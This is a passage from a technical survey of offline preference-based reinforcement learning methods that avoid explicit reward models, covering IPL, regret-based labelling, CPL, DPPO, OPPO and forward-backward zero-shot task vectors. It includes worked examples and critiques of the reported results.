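A two-stage learner may train up to four networks: the reward model, one or two value networks, and the policy. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, argue that errors carry over from one network to the next and that each extra network adds settings to choose. One such setting is how long to train the reward model. In their tests, too few steps underfitted it and too many overfitted it, and both made the policy worse. Finding the right number of steps requires holding out preference pairs from an already small labeled set.

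A second argument is that people judge whole clips, so a network that predicts their answers has direct training data, while no data show how an answer divides over a clip's 50 steps. An, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, plotted learned rewards against true ones for a one-legged hopping robot and found that they matched poorly. Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reward*, argue that a single number per step limits the information that passes from the labels to the policy, particularly in tasks where the worth of an action depends on what came before it.

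### Reading the reward off the Q-function

Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), Hejna and Sadigh's method, uses the equation that defines the Q-function in reverse. A two-stage learner has the reward and solves for Q, while IPL has Q and solves for the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

For a fixed policy, every Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so there is no need to learn both.

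In the earlier example, the walker is tipping forward with its left leg in the air. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99. Swinging the leg ahead has a Q-value of 50 and leads to a state worth 50, so the implied reward is 50 − 49.5 = 0.5. Pulling the leg back has a Q-value of 20.3 and leads to a state worth 20, so the implied reward is 20.3 − 19.8, also 0.5. The Q-values therefore differ only because the two actions lead to states with different values.

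IPL puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts $Q$ until they fit the labels. It alternates this with a second update that fits $V$ to the Q-values of recorded actions using IQL's lopsided error, and this update can also use the unlabelled recordings. The second update is necessary because the equation holds for any policy, even a bad one, and $Q$ describes behaviour worth copying only if $V$ leans towards the value of the best recorded action. IPL then extracts the policy by weighted imitation, as IQL does.

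Equal-length comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every reward, and since Q and $V$ rise together during training, the implied rewards can grow without limit. Hejna and Sadigh therefore add a penalty on the square of the implied reward. Without it, the score on one hopper dataset fell from 74 to 10, and on a walker dataset from 60 to 5. But the penalty sets the constant by pulling rewards towards zero, which is a convention and not something learned from the labels. If people want a task finished quickly, the rewards need to be negative until the end, and the penalty won't make them negative.

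IPL's results are more modest than the argument for it. On eight datasets with human labels, Hejna and Sadigh report that IPL matched or beat their own two-stage learner on six, counting near-ties. Comparing average scores alone, the two-stage learner was ahead on six, four of them narrowly. They also found that IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2, and attribute this to the lack of a reward model. But the entire gap comes from one hopper dataset, where the two-stage runs had a standard deviation of 35. Over the other seven datasets, the averages are 4.5 for IPL and 4.4 for the two-stage learner. IPL uses about a fifth fewer parameters than a method with an ordinary reward model, and about a tenth as many as Preference Transformer. Its implied reward keeps changing while the policy is learning from it, and on some datasets performance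 peaked early and then declined.

### Two accounts of what people judge

IPL removes the reward network but still assumes that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. In the walker example, it therefore predicts that people are equally likely to prefer a one-step clip of the leg swinging forward or one of the leg pulling back, even though the second shows the start of a fall. If a person picks the first, IPL can only fit that choice by treating the forward swing as more rewarding in itself.

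Under the regret model that Knox and colleagues proposed, the person is judging the decisions. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a $k$-step clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\right]$$

A clip's regret is the best return available from its starting state, minus both the reward collected in the clip and the best return still available from its final state. An optimal clip has zero regret, however bad its starting state.

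Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A the car starts out safe and drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In clip B the car starts out in danger and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −10 for a crash and −2 for a scrape.

| | Clip A: towards the wall | Clip B: escape with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
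| Best return available at the start | 0 | −2 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best return available at the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 10) = 10 | −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0 |

Clip A's summed reward is 2 higher than B's, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. But B's regret is 10 lower than A's, so the regret model makes B almost certain to be preferred. The difference between the models can matter just as much when the summed rewards are equal. For the two-step clips towards and away from a goal, with a reward of −1 per step, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* gives the retreating clip a regret of 4 and the advancing clip a regret of 0. The regret model therefore predicts a 98% chance that the advancing clip is preferred, while summed reward predicts 50%. The two models agree when both clips start in the same state,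 run to the end of the episode and involve no chance.

Regret also resolves some of the ambiguities that summed reward leaves. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of every possible pair, made by regret, determine which policies are optimal. This holds even if the labeller never makes a mistake and episodes can end early. In the earlier choice between a safe action and an even gamble, a labeller who judges by regret prefers the gamble if it is worth taking, whether it happens to win or lose, so the answers show whether to gamble.

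This method makes the strong assumption that the labeller knows how well things could have gone from every state in the clip. Most people can judge this when the clip shows a car and a wall, but it is harder with a robotic hand that has 24 joints.

### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people recruited online. Each person learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and every move had a small cost. Blunders were easy to spot but the best route was hard to work out, so the task did not favour the regret model by making optimal play obvious.

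The average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% for the chosen answer. Regret describes people's choices better, but both models leave most of the variation in those choices unexplained. A separate check supports this ranking, because among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the van's prospects more.

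The choice of model affected the learned policies mainly when labels were scarce. With about 20 to 90 preferences, rewards fitted under the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than those fitted under the summed-reward model. With 180 or more, both models always produced one. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of pairs specifically to improve the summed-reward model's performance, and without that batch the model did worse than a van moving at random.

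All the participants had been told the rewards in dollars, so the test was better controlled than ordinary labelling, where the reward is only in the labeller's mind. Knox and colleagues suspected that training or the wording of the question could affect whether people judge decisions or outcomes, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that experimenters could move preferences towards either model. A designer may therefore be able to instruct labellers to judge in the way the algorithm assumes.

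### Log-probabilities in place of rewards

If people judge by regret, their answers carry information about the optimal policy, so the learner can find that policy without learning a reward or value function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) derives a method called CPL from this observation.

The derivation uses a variant of reinforcement learning that maximises return plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. A temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In this variant the best policy chooses each action with a probability that depends only on its advantage, and the relation can be inverted:

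$$\pi^*(a|s) = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

The regret of a clip is minus the sum of its advantages. Substituting log-probabilities for advantages gives each clip a score $S$ that depends on the policy alone, and the scores of two clips give the chance that a person prefers $\sigma^+$ to $\sigma^-$:

$$S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t|s_t), \qquad P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{S(\sigma^-)}}$$

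CPL trains the policy to make the observed answers likely under this formula. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and there is no discount. In the preferred two-step clip, the policy gives the recorded actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so their product is 0.2. In the rejected clip, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, so their product is 0.02. The predicted chance of the observed answer is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.02), or 91%. Training increases this chance by making the preferred actions more probable and the rejected ones less probable. The stray constant that IPL had to penalise cannot appear in CPL, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must add up to 1.

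Many policies can still fit a limited set of labels equally well. Suppose a second policy moves most of its probability to torques that aren't in the data, so that both products shrink tenfold, from 0.2 and 0.02 to 0.02 and 0.002. Its prediction is still 91%. CPL separates the two policies by multiplying the rejected clip's sum of log-probabilities by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the first policy's prediction becomes 59% and the second's 31%, so training favours the policy that stays with recorded actions.

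Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat a two-stage learner built on IQL in five of the six tasks when the input was the robot's state, and roughly matched it when the input was camera images. With images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for the two-stage learner. CPL's lead was larger when every clip was compared with every other, but that requires more than three million pairs for 2,500 clips.

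The labels in these tests came from a program that computed regret using the value estimates of an agent already trained to succeed every time. CPL has no step that carries value back from later states to earlier ones, so anything it learns about consequences beyond the end of a clip has to come from the labeller. A labeller that knows the value of every state supplies that information perfectly. If a person judged only what the clip shows, CPL would learn what looks good within the clip, whereas IPL and the two-stage methods could still estimate the later consequences.

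Hejna and colleagues also used human labels, 100 or 500 per dataset. CPL scored 109 on one hopper dataset, against 89 for the two-stage learner, but only 48 against 72 on a walker dataset. They suggest that the walker labels did not follow regret because a single person had produced them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the method's success depends on a property of the labeller that is hard to check beforehand.

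### Moving the policy towards preferred clips

An and colleagues' method, DPPO, does without any theory of how people turn rewards into choices. It requires only that the policy act more like the preferred clip than the rejected one. The distance $d(\pi,\sigma)$ between a policy and a clip is the average gap, over the clip's states, between the action the policy would take and the recorded action. Training maximises

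$$\log \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}$$

which brings the policy closer to preferred clips and pushes it away from rejected ones. The factor $\lambda$ keeps the policy from drifting away from both, and CPL's version is an adaptation of it.

A few hundred labelled pairs would cover little of a large dataset, so DPPO first trains a *preference predictor*, a network that takes two clips and estimates which one a person would choose. It then draws pairs from the unlabelled recordings and trains the policy on the predictor's outputs. An and colleagues noticed that the predictor could predict a strong preference between two almost identical clips, such as two 50-step windows of the same walk that start a few steps apart. Performance depended on a penalty they added to keep predictions near 50% for heavily overlapping clips.

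DPPO treats all the steps of a clip alike. If the walker strides well for 40 steps and stumbles for the last 10, rejecting the clip pushes the policy away from the good strides as much as from the stumble, and only other pairs containing similar strides can correct this. The method also turns each prediction into a firm label, so a 51% guess counts as much as a 99% one. An and colleagues list this and the lack of a model of labelling mistakes as limitations. In their tests with human labels, DPPO still did better on average than Preference Transformer.

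### How much of the reward is gone

The three methods do without a reward model to different degrees. IPL still has an implicit reward throughout training, equal to $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under ideal conditions, IPL reaches the optimal policy for the reward with the best penalised fit to the labels. A two-stage learner that fitted the same reward would reach the same policy. IPL could therefore fail in Tu and colleagues' six-state example, where a reward that fits every label leads the agent to join two recordings into a bad path. IPL removes the errors that come from training a separate reward network, but not those that come from having too few labels.

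CPL also implies a reward, $\alpha \log \pi(a|s)$ for each step. In the variant with the randomness bonus, this reward gives every state a value of exactly zero and makes $\pi$ the optimal policy. The same construction works for any policy that gives every action some probability. Hejna and colleagues count it as a strength that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward, however few labels it has, but because the construction is so general, this guarantee does not show that the implied reward is close to the one people have in mind. A designer can inspect the implied reward by plotting log-probabilities along a recording, as one would plot a learned reward.

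DPPO doesn't score single steps, but it still has two stages and a learned predictor between the labels and the policy. The predictor's errors replace those of a reward model. They probably do less harm, because DPPO learns no value function and so doesn't search over joined recordings, where small errors can add up. Without a value function, it also can't plan beyond the clip.

The categories are loose. Yang and colleagues' 2026 paper on reward-free representations lists Preference Transformer among the methods without a reward model, while An and colleagues and Kang and colleagues class it as a two-stage method, which fits its design.

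There is also evidence that the reward model was never the main weakness. Hejna and Sadigh's version of the ordinary two-stage learner, with better tuning and data augmentation, scored 70 and 103 on two hopper datasets, while the Preference Transformer paper reported 12 and 58 for the same kind of learner. Those changes made a larger difference than removing the reward network did. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, and found that they led to policies of similar quality over 12 offline tasks, much as OPRL's reward models had in the maze. This weakens the argument that errors in the reward carry over directly to the policy.

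### Direct methods since 2025

Recent work mostly repairs or reuses CPL. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that earlier methods treat recorded clips as if an optimal policy had produced them, which distorts the estimated likelihood of the preference labels. Their method labels each clip with the policy that generated it and accounts for that policy when measuring regret. They report significant improvements in offline control tasks. With old logs, the generating policy may be unknown, so users of the method would have to estimate it.

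*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) uses a variant of CPL in its method for learning safe policies from fixed data. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) keeps CPL's loss but has a vision-language model, rather than a person, compare the clips. The regret assumption must then hold for the model's judgements. Knox and colleagues' evidence is about people, so it does not show whether this is true.

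*RoDiF* (2026) addresses wrong labels, a problem An and colleagues left open. It uses corrupted human preferences to fine-tune diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random starting point. When the clips being compared are single responses to the same prompt, both IPL and CPL reduce to Direct Preference Optimization, a widely used method for training chatbots. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the regret model to language models.

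### OPPO: the task as a vector

Kang and colleagues' offline preference-guided policy optimization (OPPO) trains one policy that can imitate many kinds of recorded behaviour, and uses the preferences to find a vector that determines which kind the policy produces. Storing the task in this vector distinguishes OPPO from IPL, CPL and DPPO, which came out in the same year.

The first component is an encoder, a transformer that reads a recorded trajectory and compresses it into a vector $z$. The second is a policy $\pi(a|s,z)$, which receives the vector and is trained to reproduce the trajectory it came from. This part of the training fits both components together without labels, so $z$ has to encode whatever distinguishes one trajectory from another. For the walker, one region of the vector space might represent brisk walking and another stumbling.

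The preferences enter through one more vector, $z^*$, which stands for the behaviour people want most. Kang and colleagues assume that a person compares each clip with an imagined ideal and chooses the one that resembles it more. The preferred trajectory's vector $z^+$ should therefore be closer to $z^*$ than the rejected one's, $z^-$, by at least a margin $m$:

$$L = \max\left(\lVert z^* - z^+\rVert - \lVert z^* - z^-\rVert + m,\; 0\right)$$

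If $z^*$ is 5 away from the preferred trajectory and 3 from the rejected one, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 3. Once the distances are 2 and 6, the loss is zero and the pair no longer moves $z^*$. Each answer places $z^*$ on one side of the plane halfway between two trajectories, and many answers confine it to a small region.

OPPO repeats two updates in turn:

1. Draw recorded trajectories, encode them, and train the encoder and the policy to reproduce them.
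2. Draw preference pairs, and use the loss above to move $z^*$ and to adjust the encoder.

The second update uses the preference labels to change the encoder so that good trajectories lie close together. Without it, a space trained only to reproduce trajectories may separate them by features that are irrelevant to the preferences. After training, the agent acts with $\pi(a|s,z^*)$, where OPPO has learned the target $z^*$ from the comparisons. With a Decision Transformer, the designer has to guess a target return, which is especially hard when the reward model's scale is arbitrary.

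The policy performed better overall when given $z^*$ than when given the vector of the best recorded trajectory. Its scores over nine locomotion datasets totaled 718 with $z^*$, 582 with the vector of the highest-scoring recorded trajectory, and 449 with that of the lowest-scoring one. On one walker dataset, however, the policy scored higher with the worst trajectory's vector (73) than with the best trajectory's (65). Each figure averages three runs, and the main results used 50,000 scripted labels.

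These results provide little evidence about the bottleneck that motivated the method. A reward model gives one number per step, but that number can vary with the state and action, so it can describe a complicated task. It is inadequate when the right judgement depends on history. If a robot must touch the left wall and then the right one, it may be in the same position in the middle of the room before and after the first touch, and a reward for single steps cannot distinguish the two moments unless the state includes a memory. OPPO's encoder reads the whole trajectory and could record the order in its vector. But the labels in the locomotion tests came from a reward for single steps, so those tests could not show this advantage.

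OPPO is an early method that specifies a task by a vector, $z^*$. Its ablation tested whether preferences should also change the networks, a question that later methods had to answer. When Kang and colleagues used the preference labels to update only $z^*$ and trained the encoder on reproduction alone, the total score over three datasets was 184, compared with 200 for the full method. Adjusting the encoder with preferences helped most on the hopper, helped about half as much on the walker, and made no difference on the cheetah.

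## Find the task in a pretrained representation at test time

OPPO trains its policy by imitation, so the vectors it chooses from represent kinds of behaviour already in the recordings. The third approach instead pretrains a policy network to do well on any reward that a short vector can describe, and uses the preference pairs only to find the vector. The pretraining method comes from *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from recordings without rewards and must later produce a policy for a new reward without further training.

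### Counting future visits

A Q-function combines where the agent will go with how much reward it will collect there. A Q-function for walking is therefore no help with flipping, although the walker's legs and the floor are the same. The *successor measure* keeps only the first part. It is a discounted count of the visits a policy will make to a set $X$ of states and actions:

$$M^\pi(s_0,a_0,X) = \sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr\left((s_t,a_t)\in X \mid s_0,a_0,\pi\right)$$

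The definition counts visits to sets because, as *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) points out, an agent rarely returns to exactly the same state.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the counts over all states add up to 100. Suppose the walker is tipping forward. If it swings its leg ahead and then follows its policy, 90 of the 100 discounted visits are to upright states and 10 to states on the floor. If it pulls the leg back, the counts are 20 and 80. To get a Q-value, multiply each count by the reward found there and add up:

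$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\, r(s',a')$$

A reward of 1 for being upright and 0 for lying down gives the two actions Q-values of 90 and 20. Reversing the reward changes the Q-values to 10 and 80 without any relearning.

An agent needs more than this, because the counts describe only one policy. The value of 80 is what a walking policy would earn for lying down after a mistake, and a policy that lay down on purpose would earn more. A zero-shot method needs the successor measures of a family of policies that includes a good one for every reward that might come up.

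### Two networks and a vector

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, showed how to build such a family. They label each policy $\pi_z$ with a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers and train two networks, $F$ and $B$, whose inner product approximates the successor measure:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s_0,a_0,ds,da) \approx F(s_0,a_0,z)^\top B(s,a)\,\rho(ds,da)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of states and actions in the recordings. The pair of networks is called a *forward–backward representation*, or FB. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) interprets $F$ as a summary of the expected future after an action, and $B$ as a summary of the possible routes to a state. If the inner product of $F$ and $B$ is large, the policy will often visit that state.

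Suppose $d = 2$, and the walker is upright in half of the recorded steps and on the floor in the other half. Let $B$ be (1, 0) for upright states and (0, 1) for states on the floor. To represent 90 upright visits and 10 visits to the floor, $F$ must satisfy $F_1 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 90$ and $F_2 \times 1 \times 0.5 = 10$, so $F$ is (180, 20).

If we now substitute the factorisation into the formula for the Q-value, the reward enters only through a single vector:

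$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[B(s,a)\,r(s,a)\right]$$

The *task vector* $z_r$ is the average embedding of the recorded steps, each weighted by its reward. For the upright reward it is (0.5, 0), and the Q-value is 180 × 0.5 = 90, as before.

The policies are still undefined. Touati and Ollivier let each one choose the action with the highest inner product between $F$ and its own vector:

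$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

When $z = z_r$, the expression being maximised is the Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ for the reward $r$, so this policy always takes the action with the highest value under its own Q-function. No policy can improve on one with that property, so $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal. If the factorisation is exact for every $z$, $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for every bounded reward $r$. A designer who wants the walker on the floor uses $z = (0, 0.5)$ instead. This selects a different policy, for which $F$ might be (10, 190), giving a Q-value of 95.

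The designer can also write down some task vectors without any rewards. To make the agent reach a particular state, the designer sets $z$ to $B$ of that state, and to make it avoid others on the way, subtracts a multiple of their embeddings.

The size of $d$ limits this method. With finitely many states and actions, Touati and Ollivier guarantee an exact factorisation once $d$ exceeds the number of state–action pairs, which is impractical for a robot. About 100 dimensions were enough for navigation in their experiments, but a short vector loses information. If a reward is uncorrelated with every component of $B$, then $z_r = 0$ and the agent treats it as zero reward. For rewards it does capture, the vector loses fine local detail before long-range structure.

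With approximate networks, the policy is guaranteed to lose at most $3\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the estimated visit density. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.98, the density averages 50, so a 1% error means $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The bound then allows a loss of 75, although the highest possible return is 50. The bound shows that better networks give better policies, but it is too loose to guarantee good performance from networks of realistic accuracy.

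### Pretraining without rewards

To train $F$ and $B$, a learner needs recorded transitions, in which action $a$ took the walker from state $s$ to $s'$, and a second state $s^\dagger$ drawn at random from the recordings. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang and colleagues use the standard loss for this, here with $B$ depending on the state alone, as in their experiments:

$$L_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^\dagger) - \gamma\, \bar F(s',\pi_z(s'),z)^\top \bar B(s^\dagger)\right)^2\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\right]$$

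The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. The squared term makes successive predictions consistent. If the networks predict a visit density of 60 for $s^\dagger$ from the next state, the prediction from the current state should be 0.98 × 60 = 58.8, apart from any visit on the next step. The last term accounts for that visit by raising the prediction for the state the walker reached, $s'$. Every recorded transition therefore counts as a visit, and the loss does not require $s^\dagger$ to equal $s'$, which almost never happens when states are continuous.

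A second loss penalises the distance between $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ and the identity matrix. Doubling $B$ and halving $F$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the penalty is used to fix their scale. It also stops several components of $B$ from encoding the same thing. In the two-state example, it would multiply both embeddings by $\sqrt 2$. The *orthonormality* it encourages matters later, when preferences replace rewards.

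Finally, since torques are continuous and the learner can't try them all, it trains a policy network to output actions with a high $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. All three parts train together, with a new $z$ at every step. Yang and colleagues draw half of these vectors uniformly from a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ and half from the embeddings of recorded states, so half of the practice tasks are to reach a recorded state. They pretrain one model per robot, for 3 million steps on 5 million transitions.

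The training is partly circular, since $F$ describes policies that are themselves defined through $F$. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proposes a simpler one-step version, which fits the two networks to the recorded sequences of actions and then derives the policies from those networks. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared ordinary FB with methods that use *successor features*, which predict the discounted sum of a fixed set of state features. FB consistently did best, and most ways of learning the state features separately were unreliable. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $F$ is exactly the successor feature of $B$, once $B$ has been normalised by its covariance. FB has the advantage of learning the features and the predictions together.

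### Other ways to encode a task

Several other methods turn a task into a vector. HILP, from *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (2024), maps states into a space where states that are close in time lie close together, and trains a policy to move through that space in whatever direction $z$ points. RLDP, from *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), learns its state features by predicting the features of the next state, with a regulariser to stop the features of different states from becoming too similar. It then treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features, with $z$ as the weights. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, start from behaviours instead of rewards. They prove that a single set of basis functions can be combined to give the visit counts of any policy, so a new task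 requires only the right combination weights. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, use a transformer instead of a weighted sum. It compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a code for the policy, and the system is trained on a wide variety of random reward functions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists another family of methods, which learn a simulator of the world and plan in it, so much of the computation happens at test time.

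### Why "zero-shot" still needs rewards

The "zero" in zero-shot reinforcement learning means only that the policy needs no further training for a new task. These methods still need data about the task, because somebody has to supply the rewards for a sample of recorded steps to compute $z_r$. The sample is typically 10,000 steps in the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues follow. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that the methods are unsuited to zero-shot generalisation in the usual sense, where an agent should succeed at a new task on the first attempt with no data about it.

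Once the vector is known, however, the policy is ready to use. In *P-BFM* (2026), a humanoid robot's controller receives tasks specified in different ways as vectors, and the same policy network carries them out over different terrains without training for any of these tasks. For preference learning, the open question is how to find the vector from people's comparisons of clips, without rewards for individual steps.

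### From preference pairs to a task vector

One way to find the task vector is to fit an ordinary reward network to the preference pairs, score the recordings with it, and average $B$ times the score over the recordings. Yang and colleagues tried this on two walker tasks, running and flipping. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and the policies did much worse than those whose task vectors came from the true rewards.

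FB-PbRL, their own method, skips the reward network. Its *test-time variant* freezes everything from pretraining and searches for $z$ alone. The derivation takes four steps:

1. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the components of $B$, so that $r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top \psi$ for some unknown weights $\psi$.
2. Substitute this into the definition of the task vector, which gives $z = \mathbb{E}[BB^\top]\,\psi$. Orthonormality makes the matrix approximately the identity, so $z \approx \psi$. The vector that selects the policy is then also the vector of reward weights.
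3. Average $B$ over the $k$ steps of a segment and call the result $B(\sigma)$. The summed reward of the segment is $k\,B(\sigma)^\top z$.
4. Put these sums into the Bradley–Terry model and divide them by $k$, which assumes that labelling noise grows in proportion to the length of the segment.

The result depends only on $z$ and two average embeddings:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \frac{e^{z^\top B(\sigma^+)}}{e^{z^\top B(\sigma^+)} + e^{z^\top B(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad L(z) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-)\right]$$

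Yang and colleagues point out that this has the form of a *contrastive loss*. SimCLR, a method for learning image features, uses such a loss to pull the embeddings of matching images together and push others apart. Here the search moves $z$ towards the preferred segments and away from the rejected ones.

Suppose one step of the search, in two dimensions, starts at $z = (1, 0)$, and the embeddings of the preferred and rejected clips are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their inner products with $z$ are 0.8 and 0.6, so the predicted chance of the observed answer is $1/(1+e^{-0.2})$, or 0.55. The negative gradient of the loss is the difference between the two embeddings, (0.2, −0.2), multiplied by the predicted chance of the other answer, 0.45, which gives (0.09, −0.09). Adding this to $z$ gives (1.09, −0.09), and rescaling to length 1 gives roughly (0.997, −0.082). The predicted chance of the observed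 answer rises from 55.0% to 55.4%.

With only this pair, the search would end at (0.71, −0.71), which is nearly at right angles to the preferred clip, because the loss depends only on the difference between the clips and both have a large second component. OPPO treats its vector as an imagined ideal trajectory and places it close to the preferred ones. In FB-PbRL, $z$ holds reward weights, so it need not resemble any clip.

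The same derivation works for any method whose reward is linear in $z$, and Yang and colleagues write it out for HILP. In their formula, the reward of a step is the change in the state's embedding, multiplied by $z$. Adding up these changes over a clip cancels every embedding except the first and last. A full stride that returns the walker to the same posture at the same speed therefore gets the same score as standing still, whatever $z$ is, so comparisons of repetitive movements would give the search very little information. Functional reward encodings don't fit the derivation, since their codes are not weights in a sum.

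### Few numbers to fit

The main advantage of the test-time variant is that the labels have to determine far fewer numbers. In Yang and colleagues' study, the task vector has 100 components for the walker and for a point robot in a maze, and 50 for the other robots. The reward network in their experiments has three layers of 256 units, or roughly 140,000 weights for the walker. Since an answer to a comparison carries at most about one bit of information, 2,000 answers can estimate 100 numbers far better than 140,000.

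The labels also need to supply less information. In a two-stage method, the reward network has to learn from the comparisons which postures belong together. $B$ has already used millions of unlabelled steps to group states by how a policy can reach them, so the labels are only needed to weight those groups.

The policy needs no further training after the search. The same pretrained walker model is used for standing, walking, running and flipping, and each new task requires a set of comparisons and a brief optimisation. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search over task vectors for 500 steps, which took at most 1.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Without fine-tuning, FB-PbRL had higher average returns than the earlier offline preference methods on three of Yang and colleagues' four simulated domains.

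### The reward that remains

The search lacks a reward model only in a narrow sense, though Yang and colleagues present this absence as one of its two attractive features. With $B$ frozen, the loss above is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes from a weighted sum. The inputs are the differences $B(\sigma^+) - B(\sigma^-)$, and the weights are $z$. Once $z$ is fitted, $B(s,a)^\top z$ scores every step in the recordings, which is all a reward model does. Yang and colleagues also treat the search as an estimate of the reward weights $\psi$ in their proof of a performance bound.

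A designer can therefore inspect the implied reward, as in the two-stage approach. But the policy $\pi_z$ is trained to maximise this reward, so it can still exploit errors in it. The small number of weights protects the method by leaving less room for odd rewards that happen to fit the labels. The method therefore probably outperformed the reward network because a linear reward on pretrained features generalised better than a flexible one trained from scratch.

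Step 2 of the derivation also needs more support. Yang and colleagues checked that all eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]$ stayed above 0.0001 on the walker tasks. This shows that the matrix has an inverse, but treating $z$ and $\psi$ as the same vector requires it to be close to the identity. Suppose the matrix had 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal. Reward weights of (1, 1) would then correspond to the task vector (1, 0.25), and an agent given (1, 1) would put four times too much emphasis on the second feature. This is easy to correct by computing the matrix from the recordings and multiplying the fitted weights by it.

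### A convex loss on a sphere

Yang and colleagues also claim that the search is a *convex* problem. In a convex problem, the straight line between two points on the graph of the loss never passes below the graph, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. The claim is correct for logistic regression if $z$ can be any vector. But FB-PbRL keeps $z$ on a sphere, to match the vectors used in pretraining, and a sphere is not a convex set because the line between two points on it leaves the sphere. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on the unit circle, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71 and lies inside it.

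Restricting $z$ to a sphere can create local minima that trap the search. Suppose a labeller declares a tie between two clips whose embeddings differ by (1, 0), and in a second pair prefers the clip whose embedding exceeds the other's by (0, 0.1). The loss on the tie is lowest when $z$ gives both clips the same score, which happens at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The preference favours (0, 1), but a search that begins near (0, −1) will stay there, because turning in either direction raises the loss on the tie by more than it lowers the loss on the preference. The agent then learns the opposite of the wanted task. Without the sphere, the search could move straight from (0, −1) through the origin to (0, 1), and the loss would fall all the way.

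It is unclear how often this happens in practice, but it may be rare. When most answers point the same way, the loss on the sphere is close to a linear function, whose only minimum there is roughly in the direction of the average difference between preferred and rejected clips. When Yang and colleagues started from four vectors instead of one in the version of the method that fine-tunes the networks, final performance did not improve. One could also easily avoid the constraint during the search by fitting $z$ freely, with a small penalty on its length, and rescaling it at the end, since the best policy doesn't depend on the reward's scale.

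### Cosines in place of sums

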